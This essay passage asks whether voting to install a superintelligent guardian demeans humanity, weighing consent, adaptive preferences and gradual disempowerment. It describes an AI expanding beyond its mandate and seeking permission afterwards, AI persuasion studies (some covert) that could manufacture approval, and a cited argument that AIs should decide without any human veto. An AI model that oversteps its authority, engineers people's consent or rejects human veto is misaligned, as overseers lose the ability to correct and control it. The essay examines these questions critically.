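Humanity thus fails List and Pettit's test and only partly passes Gilbert's. The philosopher Collins argues that a group that isn't an agent can still have abilities, but that one as large as humanity can't have obligations. If that is right, humanity may be able to create a guardian, but it has no duty of self-respect that doing so could violate. Any such duties would belong to individual people.

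People can still be insulted as members of a group that isn't an agent. Wackenheim's critics thought his shows insulted people with dwarfism, who don't form an agent either. But for humanity to insult itself, humanity would also have to do the insulting. In the guardian vote, 49 people approve a low opinion of all 100. Each of the 49 may be insulting herself, but they are also insulting the other 51, and they can't waive those people's complaint for them.

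### Losing a fair vote

A supporter of the guardian could answer that nobody insults the losers of a fair vote. The philosopher Thomas Christiano bases democracy's authority on public equality, which *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains as treating people as equals in ways they can recognize as equal treatment. Each of the 21 had one vote, as did each of the 49. Letting the 21 have their way would have given their opinions more weight than those of the majority, and left the 49 and the 30 children without protection from nuclear war. Waldron similarly thinks majority voting respects people who disagree about a decision they have to share.

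This is a good defence of version 1. The 21 have ten years to argue for a different result. If renewal requires more than half the votes, they need to persuade only 14 of the 49 to tie the vote and end the guardian's term. Under version 4, all 49 could change their minds the next morning and it would make no difference. The 21 would have been treated as equals in the vote, but its result would have abolished the procedure that treated them that way. Rost describes how the Roman Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency, but for six months at most, and only to preserve the existing constitution. In 458 BC Cincinnatus took the post, dealt with the crisis and resigned after sixteen days.

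A fair procedure also doesn't make every result respectful. Villagers could count every vote correctly and still decide to put up a sign calling the people across the river fools. The claim that humans judge badly is fairer than the sign because it applies to everyone, including those who voted for it. But the 21 may still resent the claim, especially since the 49 trusted their own judgment enough to impose it on them.

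Christiano's standard becomes harder to meet once the guardian is governing. Suppose it diverts water from one region to another for reasons no human can follow. It may have given everyone's interests equal weight, but people in the region that lost water can't tell whether it did. Rost thinks any authority whose abilities so far exceeded those of the people it governed would have this problem.

The 49 can't solve this problem by pointing out how good the guardian's decisions are. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to conclude that someone has a right to rule because she knows more. Rost also cites Pettit's view that people lack freedom if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if he is kind and never uses that power. The yes voters need the referendum to supply the authority that expertise can't, and later referendums to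 keep the guardian's power under control.

Rost examines a hypothetical arrangement much like version 1, in which a superintelligence has a limited task, human institutions can override it, and its authority expires unless they renew it. Rost finds that this arrangement seriously fails four of six tests, even if the system tries to do its job. If a central bank explains itself badly, politicians can still question its governor or appoint a new one. With a superintelligence, these checks all depend on the overseers' ability to judge its work, so they tend to fail together. Rost suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can judge it by its results. That limit is easier to meet for two vetoes than for every major public question.

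### What people would have agreed to

Supporters might also argue that those who didn't consent would have done so under better conditions. People accept this kind of argument in hospitals, where doctors may give an unconscious patient a blood transfusion she needs because she would have agreed to it. Consent that someone would have given is not actual consent, even of a weak kind, and Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, asks why it should count.

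A further objection is that the patient would have agreed because she wants to live, and that this desire seems to justify the transfusion without any mention of consent. Enoch replies that doctors don't need to know why she would have agreed. She might fear death, or want to see her family or finish a philosophy paper, and any of these reasons would do. Similarly, a biologist may need to know only that a substance dissolves in water, whichever of several physical structures makes it soluble. The fact that the patient would have agreed can likewise matter whatever her reason was.

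To find out when it matters, Enoch compares two other unconscious patients, a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids transfusions and a man who is terrified of needles. Both would have refused treatment if awake. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the man, but that treating the Christian Scientist is at least more troubling. She identifies with her faith and has built her life around it, so treating her would be an "assault on her very self". The man would probably be glad to lose his fear.

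Enoch concludes that autonomy involves two concerns. Non-alienation means being able to live by one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty means having the last word on matters that are one's own to decide. He illustrates sovereignty with a dinner at which his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt. His deep commitments don't concern salt, but what he eats is his to decide. Hypothetical consent can sometimes show that an act respects a person's commitments, but it can't replace that person's decision on a matter that is theirs to decide.

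Enoch thinks that in politics it matters both that government fits people's deepest commitments and that people have a say in it. He calls theories that base political authority on hypothetical consent "hopeless". A government could act in line with everyone's deepest commitments and still be a dictatorship if they had no say.

This makes hypothetical consent nearly useless against the 21, who were awake and refused. Some may have voted no out of a reflex fear of machines, like the man with the needles, and might later be glad to have been overruled. That would answer a complaint about alienation, but they would still have lost the final say over the decision.

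The argument works better for the children and the unborn, because nobody can ask them yet. Version 1 protects almost anything they might come to care about, since most commitments require staying alive. It is much harder to say whether they would agree to version 3, because nobody knows what they will want from a school or a tax system. Doctors also have to start asking an unconscious patient once she wakes up, but under version 4 the guardian never has to start asking.

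### What humanity would want if it knew more

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a much more ambitious use of people's hypothetical wishes, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, and it would act where those wishes agreed. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, you choose box A because you think it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense you want box B even though you chose A.

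Yudkowsky thought his method should make it easier to block an agreement than to create one, so that a bare majority wouldn't automatically get what it wants. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people might give way to a strong, clear one held by 10%. He also wanted humanity to remain ultimately in charge of its own future. If most of the 49 voted casually and the 21 had thought hard about their objections, his method might reject the guardian that won the referendum.

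As a source of evidence, the method has clear advantages over a referendum. It could take account of children, and a misleading campaign wouldn't distort it. Enoch accepts hypothetical tests as evidence, and compares them to a Christian asking what Jesus would do. Whether such a test can also authorize anything depends on why people's wishes matter. If we count votes to find out what is good for people, better-informed hypothetical votes are an improvement, but if we count them because people are entitled to decide, hypothetical votes can't authorize anything because nobody cast them. Someone who voted no may also find it more insulting to hear that a cleverer version of her would have voted yes than to lose.

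Yudkowsky's proposal might have an answer to this, because wiser people would also have opinions about how to treat actual people who disagree with them. Enoch makes a similar point about sex. Even if a woman's ideal adviser thought that sex with someone would be good for her, the adviser wouldn't want it to happen after she had refused. A wiser humanity might likewise want a guardian only if actual people agreed to one, and then the AI would have to hold a vote after all. Basing a guardian's authority on this method would also be awkward, because humans couldn't check the calculation and would have to take the guardian's word that they had authorized it.

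### What campaigners ask for

Campaigners demand something between a worldwide vote and no consultation. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, launched the statement on 22 October 2025. Its early supporters included Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 71,000 people have signed it.

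The one-sentence statement doesn't define "buy-in". It might mean a vote, a series of favorable polls or just the absence of protest, and the public might be one country's or the world's. Buy-in sounds more like endorsement than authorization. It is also a condition for building a superintelligence, which people could welcome as a scientist or a doctor without wanting it to govern them.

The institute also commissioned a poll on superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% of the Americans polled thought superintelligence shouldn't be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that only 5% supported unregulated development. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, said that AI developers hadn't asked humanity whether this was OK: "We did – and they think it's unacceptable."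 But the institute had polled only Americans, so the results don't show what humanity as a whole thinks.

Others ask for more explicit agreement. According to Rost, some prominent researchers argue that nobody may develop superintelligence without the explicit consent of humanity as a whole. If that means every adult must agree, each of the 21 has a veto, as would a single objector among billions. Aguirre's own wording is milder. In *The choice before us*, the last chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he writes that humanity could still choose to go further with strong safety guarantees and "after a meaningful global dialogue". He fears that even if things went well, machines would plan and decide for people, who would become "spoiled children".

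Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* makes a more basic complaint against today's AI companies, that OpenAI and Anthropic released their systems "without our permission or consent". If a company installed a guardian that way, all 100 people would be worse off than the 21, who at least had a vote. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, doesn't think companies can fix this by being thoughtful or open about the principles they give their AI. Abiri wants public institutions to have authority over those principles and suggests that citizens could help draft them. Citizens would then do more than vote yes or no on someone else's proposal.

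### Would 70% vote yes?

Recent surveys give very different impressions of how many people would accept rule by AI. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* covers a telephone and online poll of 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39, conducted in autumn 2025. It describes the proposal put to them as taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI system control most public policy. Of those polled, 41% were in favour, 49% were against and 10% were unsure. The Heartland Institute, a think tank that sponsored the poll, called the results stunning and dangerous.

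The Collective Intelligence Project, which surveys people around the world about AI, got a very different answer when it asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would most like community decisions to be made. Only 3.7% chose an AI that decides on their behalf, while 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues but leaves the decision to them. The participants were mostly young, urban and at ease online, so they don't represent the world's population, but we might expect such people to like AI more than most.

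| Proposal | Respondents | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| AI controls most public policy | US likely voters under 40 | 41% |
| AI determines the rights of individuals and families | US likely voters under 40 | 36% |
| AI controls the world's largest militaries, to reduce deaths in war | US likely voters under 40 | 35% |
| AI makes community decisions on people's behalf | Participants in 69 countries | 3.7% |

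Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. The American voters could only support or oppose each proposal, while the international participants could choose AI advice instead of AI rule. A ballot on the guardian would be like the American poll, and adding a third option might change its result.

People also distinguish between deciding well and having the right to decide. In the international survey, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives. But even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. A common reason was that humans are the ones affected.

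The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* found that the belief that AI would make better decisions rose slightly in each of three rounds between March and August 2025. Agnew, the organization's research director, puts that belief at 37% when AI is compared with government representatives. The organization's *Democracy and AI* puts it at 58% when AI is compared with local elected representatives. That gap is surprisingly large for such a small change in wording, so these figures need some care. *Democracy and AI* also reports that 28% would let an AI override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

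Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* describes a 2021 IE University survey in which 51% of European, 40% of American and over 75% of Chinese respondents supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Only the Chinese figure reaches 70%, and replacing some politicians falls far short of version 3.

Some of this support may have little to do with a low opinion of humanity. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute thinks many young Americans believe their institutions are so broken that AI could hardly do worse. In the international survey, 48.7% said that one of the main barriers to having a say in community decisions was that their view wouldn't change anything. Someone who votes for a guardian for this reason may think that politicians judge badly or don't listen, but still think well of her neighbours. She has no way to say so on the ballots in versions 2, 3 and 4.

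## Does approval count if the guardian shaped it or it cannot be withdrawn?

Polls about rule by AI ask people to judge something nobody has lived under. Suppose a pollster instead asks the guardian's wards twenty years into version 3, and 90% say they are glad to have it. That would be about the best reply its supporters could give to the charge that it insults people. But the wards who have lived under the guardian longest, and so know it best, are also the ones it has had the most time to influence.

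Someone can approve of being looked after before it happens, while it is happening or once it is over. The widower approved in advance when he signed the paper, though he didn't know what it was like to have a payment refused. He may also be content when his daughter refuses one, and if he later takes back control of his account, he may decide that she was right. Only his signature authorized her, and philosophers disagree about whether later endorsement can ever justify an act that nobody authorized.

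### Consent that comes late

In his early 1970s essay *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin used the phrase "future-oriented consent" for the parents' wager that Husak criticized. He offered it more as a limit on parents than as a permission, because it counts against restrictions a child could never come to accept.

Dworkin didn't extend the wager to adults. For them, he asked which restrictions rational people would agree to in advance, as insurance against their own ignorance and weakness of will. He compared such an agreement to a blank cheque, because it can't list every future measure, and he wanted strict limits on it. The authorities would have to prove that the harm was real and likely, and use the least restrictive remedy even if it was more expensive. He thought people would most readily accept paternalism that protected their ability to make and carry out their own decisions. Version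 3 puts almost no limits on future measures, and it takes many of those decisions away.

Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, goes further and argues that consent given after an act can make it permissible just as prior consent can, for adults as well as children. He tries to show that each objection to later consent counts equally against prior consent, which everyone accepts. For instance, people may approve of the past because they remember it too fondly, but they also agree to future plans through wishful thinking. Another objection is that a person may die before she can give the consent her helper was counting on. But a surgeon may also operate because somebody tricked her into thinking the patient had agreed. If we judge the surgeon by what she had good reason to believe, we must judge the helper the same way.

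Chwang thinks a person consents to an act when she doesn't mind it, in the sense that she gives up her claim to complain or be compensated. Earlier defenders had linked consent to welcoming or approving of the act, and critics took them to mean gratitude. Chwang thinks gratitude is irrelevant. If a prankster throws your bag into a river, and it turns out that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into it, you may be glad he did it and still ask him to pay for the bag. A graduate student once cited a draft of Chwang's article and asked permission afterwards. Chwang hadn't wanted the student to cite it, but he didn't mind and told him so.

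This helps with Husak's example of the man who is glad, years later, that his first wife left him. If he still holds it against her, he hasn't consented in Chwang's sense either. It also means the pollster who found 90% of wards glad of the guardian asked the wrong question. The wards might be glad that malaria has ended and still think the guardian had no right to rule them.

Even asking the wards the right question might not settle whether the guardian had insulted them. Chwang tentatively suggests that consenting afterwards may be a kind of forgiveness. But someone who forgives an insult gives up her complaint without conceding that nobody insulted her. The smoker who handed over her cigarettes had nothing to forgive, but wards who consent only afterwards may have a good deal to forgive.

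### A bet that the guardian can fix

Dworkin's wager is a real test for parents because they can lose it. A guardian that controlled the schools, as in version 3, could guarantee that it won. It might override people's wishes, teach their children to be grateful, and then cite that gratitude as proof that it had been right.

The political philosopher John Rawls saw this danger. *Paternalistic Interventions* (Fernández Núñez, 2025) opens with a passage in which Rawls says that paternalism protects people against their own irrationality. It doesn't permit attacks on their convictions and character merely because such attacks "offer the prospect of securing consent later on". Rawls did expect a paternalist to be able to argue that the person would agree once she had recovered her ability to reason. But he set two further conditions, which her later approval can't satisfy by itself. Her reason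 or will must evidently have failed, and the intervention must follow her settled aims or, if nobody knows them, aim at things such as liberty and income that people want whatever else they want.

The ballots that read "humans judge badly" do poorly on the first condition because they don't identify any particular failure. Fernández Núñez makes a similar criticism of another legal philosopher, José Juan Moreso, arguing that if we call people in general vulnerable without saying exactly how their deliberation goes wrong, we can end up justifying far too much paternalism.

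Later disapproval isn't decisive either. In *Weak Paternalism*, a man condemns the people who held him back from an unsafe bridge, but his anger doesn't make their interference wrong.

Chwang agrees that brainwashing can't produce valid consent, whether the consent comes before or after the event. If someone refused before a scientist brainwashed her and approves now, her refusal counts for more. Children are a harder case because they had no earlier opinion. Members of a cult raise their children to approve of the cult's restrictions, but nearly all good parents also teach the values by which their children will later judge them. Chwang answers that consent counts only if it comes about through the person's own reasoning, and he admits that he leaves the details vague.

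That answer may be too weak for a superintelligence. Suppose the guardian closes a region's mines against the miners' wishes, then spends an hour with each miner, answering every question truthfully. By the end, nearly all of them agree that it was right. It has deceived nobody, and it has persuaded them through their own reasoning, as Chwang requires. But if it could have persuaded them of the opposite just as easily by choosing other true facts, their agreement reflects its skill at arguing and is no evidence that closing the mines was right.

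### How far machines already change minds

The largest experiments so far suggest that AI can change political opinions by talking to people, mainly by supplying facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with 19 AI models instructed to persuade them. The conversations covered 707 political issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Participants' agreement with a political statement, rated from 0 to 100, moved 9.4 points towards the model's side compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The team estimated that an AI built for maximum persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. For GPT-4o, the model they followed up, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

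Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. Packing the conversation with checkable claims worked much better. About 30% of the claims in the most persuasive set-ups were false, compared with an average of 16%, but the falsehoods don't seem to be why those set-ups persuaded people, since one model became no more persuasive when the team told it to make things up. The guardian that wins over the miners with true facts is therefore fairly plausible.

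*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertising in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, talking to a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 20 percentage points, while a short video by a human advocate raised it by 13.5. The researchers measured opinions straight afterwards, so the results don't show how long these changes lasted.

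The result of a referendum depends on who votes as well as on what people think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models try to persuade them to sign real petitions. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who had discussed the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the other. The approaches that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A guardian facing renewal might therefore win by persuading its existing supporters to vote, without changing anyone's mind.

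All these people had agreed to have a conversation for a study. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion hidden in ordinary use. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. Over the next eight weeks, it covertly argued with some of them about universal basic income whenever the subject fit the conversation. Those voters' opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a hypothetical ballot. Another group had a single open conversation about basic income at the end, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

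Hidden persuasion worked poorly, partly because basic income never came up in conversation for 40% of the people assigned to receive it. When it did come up, people changed their minds only slightly. Users also seem to have noticed something, since they rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterward, but in a side experiment about social media, roughly 60% of a smaller effect remained after three weeks.

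These results show what recent models can do in fairly brief conversations, which is far from what a superintelligence could do over decades. There may be a limit to how persuasive AI can become. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a hundredfold increase in the computing power used for training would add only about three points, less than the gap between two releases of the same model with different later training. They also mention theories that human psychology sets hard limits on persuasion. But their estimate comes from a trend among existing models, which nobody can safely extend to a superintelligence.

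The more reassuring result doesn't carry over to the guardian either. Basic income seldom came up, and users who disliked the chatbot could go elsewhere. Under version 3, the guardian's work would come up whenever people discussed schools, taxes or hospitals, and nobody could switch to a rival. Its influence would also be harder to measure. Researchers know how far the chatbots changed opinions because they could compare those users with participants who talked about something else. A guardian of the whole world would leave no such comparison group, so nobody could work out how much of its wards' approval it had produced.

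### Wants that shrink to fit

Approval can also go wrong without persuasion. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which are wants that shrink to fit what is available. A girl in a village where girls don't go to school may stop wanting to go, and sincerely tell a visitor that she is content. Her contentment is poor evidence that the village treats her well, because bad treatment may have caused it.

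Some adjustments are admirable. A violinist who loses a finger may set out to become a conductor and come to love it. Elster distinguished deliberate changes like this from changes that happen without the person's awareness. He also pointed out that if someone is free to do something or not, her wanting to do it can't just be a reaction to having no choice. On that reasoning, a ward's approval means more if she could have ended the guardianship.

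After thirty years of version 3, people might lose interest in budgets and treaties and say they don't miss deciding them. They might have given up wanting what they couldn't have, or they might have found better things to do, as many citizens of democracies already have. A poll wouldn't distinguish the two. Critics who tell a contented woman that her contentment isn't really hers also risk insulting her, like the doctor who tells a patient what she really wants.

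Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, applies an older version of this worry to AI. Defenders of slavery in the American South, such as George Fitzhugh, claimed that the slaves were happy and that this justified their loss of freedom. Krook imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and decides what people eat, whom they date and what work they do, until they become "happy slaves". He assumes that no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy and thinks people without freedom can't be truly happy.

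That last claim is hard to believe of everyone who might live under a kind guardian, and Krook doesn't need it. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Northerners who heard the singing took it for contentment, and the singers could hardly risk correcting them. This is a good reason to give little weight to approval from people who would gain nothing, or would suffer, by saying anything else. The comparison is unfair to the guardian in some ways, since slaveholders were neither benevolent nor elected.

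### Agreeing to what nobody can follow

Wards with healthy wants might still be unable to tell how the guardian was treating them, as happened in the region that lost its water. Rost traces this problem to an assumption behind theories of legitimate government, that the minds of rulers and ruled are roughly comparable, which he calls cognitive comparability. Citizens can check on a minister because they can follow her reasons, or find somebody who can.

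Secrecy is a lesser problem than reasoning that humans can't understand. Judges in Wisconsin have used a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, and its maker refused to disclose how it works. The company could in principle publish its methods for people to examine, but publication wouldn't help if the reasoning were beyond human minds. Rost observes that a 200-page court judgment is hard to read, but a determined reader can get through it.

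Patients' consent to surgery is valid even though few of them could follow the operation, which makes it an apparent counterexample. To consent, a patient needs to know what the surgery is for, what might go wrong and what else she could do. After a hip operation, she can tell whether her hip still hurts, and other surgeons, who understand the operation, can check the work. She may have no idea whether her surgeon takes as much trouble over her as over a richer patient, but his colleagues could find out.

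By this standard people could authorize the guardian in version 1, since they know what a nuclear war is and would notice one. Version 3 is a harder case. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They can judge this from its record without assessing its reasoning. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy for an AI ruler but doubts it would work. A guardian that changed the whole economy would leave people little to compare its record with. It could also foresee which statistics people would judge it by and influence those statistics, and might be the only one able to tell whether they still measured anything people cared about.

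This doesn't show that voters couldn't authorize version 3, since people validly agree to things they understand poorly, such as marriage. It weakens their later approval more, because approval from people who can't tell good treatment from bad is poor evidence that they were treated well.

### A right that people can no longer use

Version 3 lets people drop the guardian after ten years, but they might not be able to manage without it. If the widower's daughter looks after his account for ten years, he may forget how to pay a bill, and the bank may have replaced the branch he knew with an app. He could still ask a court to end the arrangement, but he would then be unable to manage the account himself.

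Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a much larger danger of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argued that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part in culture. As AI takes over these roles, people may gradually lose their influence without any machine seizing power. Krook builds on their argument but supposes that the AI acts in people's interests throughout. In this scenario, people hand over decisions because the AI makes them better, and institutions come to prefer its decisions to human ones. Those who insist on deciding for themselves get worse results. People who have stopped deciding lose the ability to do so, and taking decisions back looks more foolish every year.

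The evidence for lost skills is thin. Krook cites a survey in which Microsoft researchers asked 319 people who use AI in office work how much they think critically while using it. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, but reporting less effort on particular tasks doesn't show that they had lost an ability. Krook also quotes a student who can't spell any more without autocorrect. Running a finance ministry is harder to relearn than spelling, and after ten years of version 3 hardly anyone under 30 would have tried it.

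People who have kept their skills can also find it hard to leave a guardian. Krook compares humanity's position to that of the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her money, work and daily schedule under a court order. She kept touring and performing, which might have suggested that she could manage her own life. The arrangement still lasted from 2008 to 2021, although she could appeal to a court and fans campaigned for her release.

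Rost likewise distinguishes a formal power to override a superintelligence from the practical ability to use it. He also expects the superintelligence's responsibilities to grow. Legislatures that saw it doing well would give it more to do. In a crisis it might exceed its authority, succeed and receive permission afterwards, which would be another case of later consent. Since most large problems are connected, it could always find a reason to take on the next one. Version 1 might therefore become version 3 without anyone voting for version 3.

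A vote to renew the guardian could therefore mean that people welcome it, or only that they fear what would happen to the hospitals without it. To keep withdrawal a practical option, the mandate might require human officials to run a few regions without the guardian for several years at a time. Those regions would probably be worse governed, but people would keep the skills needed to govern, and everyone else could compare the guardian with human government.

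### When approval is evidence

People are usually good judges of whether someone is insulting them. A nickname that sounds cruel to a stranger may be affectionate, and the person who bears it is the one to ask. So the wards' approval could be evidence that the guardian doesn't insult them. It isn't proof, since Hill's Deferential Wife approves of her marriage too. How strong this evidence is depends on five conditions.

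| Condition | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wards approve of how the guardian regards them, as well as of what it provides | Possible | Possible |
| They know they are entitled to refuse it | Yes, and each renewal reminds them | No, because the vote gave up that right |
| The guardian didn't engineer their approval | Only if people keep control of schools, news and the renewal campaign | The same, with no renewal to protect |
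| They can judge its record by their own standards | Partly | Partly |
| They can end the arrangement and cope without it | Only if they keep up the skills | No |

The first condition is easy to overlook. Tenants may be pleased with their landlord's repairs and still resent a notice saying they can't be trusted with the boiler. Similarly, a pollster would have to ask the guardian's wards how they feel about being told they can't be trusted. Whether the fourth condition is met depends on the subject. People can tell whether their children are healthy and whether they are lonely, but few could say whether a treaty was the best available.

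Version 3 as written on the ballot fails the third condition, because the guardian decides what schools teach. An amended version could leave schools, news and the conduct of referendums to people and require regular practice at governing, which would give it a fair chance of meeting all five conditions, at least for a while. The first renewal vote would be the most informative, because every voter would have been born before the guardian took office and most would remember running their own affairs. By the fourth, nobody under 40 would have known anything else, unless they had lived in one of the regions that practised governing.

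The puzzle about voters who declare that humans judge badly also applies to contented wards. Supporters of either version could answer that people judge results better than they judge policies. That is plausible for health and loneliness, but it suggests that the sentence on the ballot is too sweeping.

Version 4 can't meet the last condition however well the guardian behaves. Its wards might approve sincerely and for excellent reasons, and they might even be right that it respects them. But because they could never get rid of it, they would have the same motive to accept it if it didn't respect them. Their complaints would be more informative than their praise, because people who have every reason to get used to something and still object probably mean what they say.

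## Would choosing a superintelligent guardian demean humanity?

People already living under a guardian can at least report whether they feel demeaned, but voters have to decide beforehand, by considering what their choice would imply about them.

### Passengers and pilots

If a superintelligence would run public affairs better than any human, supporters of the guardian can describe a vote to authorize it as an ordinary admission of human limits. A plane passenger trusts a pilot with her life because she can't fly. It would be odd for her to feel ashamed of this, and admitting it doesn't mean she respects herself any less. People also rely on surgeons to operate on them and calculators to do their sums.

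Cornell would reply that a true claim can still insult. But in his example, a stranger tells a passer-by that she is overweight, an opinion nobody needed. The passenger makes her admission because she wants to get to Lisbon.

Supporters can add that the guardian wouldn't rank any human above another. When one adult takes charge of another's life, he sets himself above someone who should be his equal, which explains much of the resentment. Under the guardian, all humans would be equally far below the one in charge. Many religious people already believe that a far wiser being watches over them, and few of them think this demeans humanity. The comparison is limited because a technology company would have built the guardian, and because most of these believers think the being they worship leaves them free to run their own affairs.

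Choosing a guardian also takes judgment, because voters have to recognize their own weaknesses, compare the guardian with the governments they have, and decide what it may do. The choice could therefore be intelligent, but an intelligent act can still be demeaning. For example, a gifted writer might demean herself by writing a skillful speech about her own worthlessness.

The comparison with pilots works well for the two vetoes in version 1 of the guardian vote. A pilot decides how to fly to Lisbon, but the passengers decided to go there, just as nearly everyone has already decided to avoid nuclear war and engineered plagues. The comparison works less well for version 3, in which the guardian would also choose the goals.

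### The argument for handing decisions to AI

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes the fullest recent argument for giving AI this kind of authority. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian blogger and former visiting scholar at the research organization Forethought. He argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He also argues that these AIs should reflect on ethics and change their values when they meet good arguments, because preserving present moral opinions would preserve their mistakes.

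Bentham's Bulldog expects superintelligent AIs to be more virtuous than people, since developers can build them with moral aims, whereas evolution had no moral aims. They would also be much cleverer, which would help with problems such as stopping small groups from threatening whole civilizations. They could decide quickly when technology may be changing too fast for human deliberation. Bentham's Bulldog suspects that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would already make better decisions than most presidents if it were coherent enough to hold the office.

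Bentham's Bulldog argues against the seemingly safer option of having a superintelligence advise people and leave the decisions to them, because people often ignore moral advice they don't like. If a superintelligence told them that the suffering of wild animals mattered a great deal, most of them probably wouldn't care. Nearly every past society committed serious wrongs without noticing, and it would be suspicious if ours were an exception.

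The essay sets demanding conditions for the transfer:

- People need strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly scheming.
- The AIs must be good at philosophy, which a survey of professional philosophers might help to establish.
- They must have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and they must not want to lock in their current values.
- Their intelligence must match the decisions they take on, and they must first have done well at something less important, such as running a company.

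The guardian vote doesn't require any such trial.

Bentham's Bulldog compares the transfer to representative democracy, in which voters already hand power to the people they elect. The comparison fits an elected AI representative, such as the "President Claude" discussed on Forethought's podcast, better than it fits Version 4 of the guardian vote, which has no next election. Voters could replace President Claude at the next election, and a human could run against it. Electing it also wouldn't require any statement about human judgment, since people regularly elect representatives without declaring themselves incompetent.

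### Would people lose their say?

An obvious objection is that the transfer would disenfranchise humans. Bentham's Bulldog answers that human rule might disenfranchise far more beings, because most minds that will ever exist may be digital and people might ignore their interests completely. One of the essay's favored proposals is therefore to give digital minds political rights. They would eventually make nearly all decisions because there would be so many of them. People might also keep control of the solar system and leave the rest of the universe to AI.

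Bentham's Bulldog also questions whether people have a right to a say at all. Few people object that children can't vote, and nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer should help choose which treatments to develop. On this view, voting is valuable mainly when it leads to good decisions. Even if disenfranchisement is a real loss, Bentham's Bulldog thinks the benefits to digital minds would outweigh it, because billions of them would benefit for every human who lost power.

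None of this answers the complaint about insult, which the essay doesn't discuss. The comparison with children makes the complaint harder to avoid. Children can't vote because they haven't grown up, and telling an adult she belongs with them is a familiar insult. Pointing to large benefits doesn't help much either. If a hospital could raise a fortune by humiliating one patient, doing so might even be right, but it would still humiliate her.

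Giving digital minds the vote would avoid this insult. A woman outvoted by a trillion digital minds would have about as little influence as a ward, but she would have the same standing as each of them, and losing a vote doesn't imply that she judges badly. She might still object for other reasons, for instance if a company could create a million more voters whenever it expected to lose.

Much of the essay's argument isn't paternalistic. AIs would take over partly to protect animals and digital minds from human neglect. Here the accusation is that people care too little about others, which is different from saying that they can't manage their own lives. That accusation may hurt, but it treats people as responsible for what they do, in a way that we don't treat toddlers. The remedy, however, goes well beyond the accusation. People who mistreat animals deserve criticism, and perhaps a law to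 stop them, but that doesn't explain why someone else should also run their schools and pensions.

Bentham's Bulldog rejects a human veto over the AIs' decisions, since a beginner who could veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would only make him play worse. That is true of chess, where both of them want Carlsen to win. But a couple may reject their architect's plans even though she designs much better houses than they could, because they are the ones who will live there.

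### When standing by is disrespectful

Supporters of a guardian can also argue that it can be more disrespectful not to intervene. Suppose a woman is about to sign her house over to a swindler. Her neighbour knows this but watches and does nothing because it is her decision. He has acted as though what happens to her hardly matters, and she could reasonably feel more insulted than if he had rushed in and snatched the pen. Some philosophers conclude that treating people with equal respect and concern sometimes requires paternalism.

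If this argument is right, a superintelligence that could prevent a nuclear war but let it happen, out of respect for human self-government, would be showing a strange kind of respect. But the argument applies only when someone is about to do something very imprudent, so it supports letting a superintelligence veto catastrophic decisions much better than it supports letting one control school budgets. The neighbour could also have warned her about the swindler. Similarly, a superintelligence that warned people and argued with them wouldn't be standing idly by, even if it left every decision to them.

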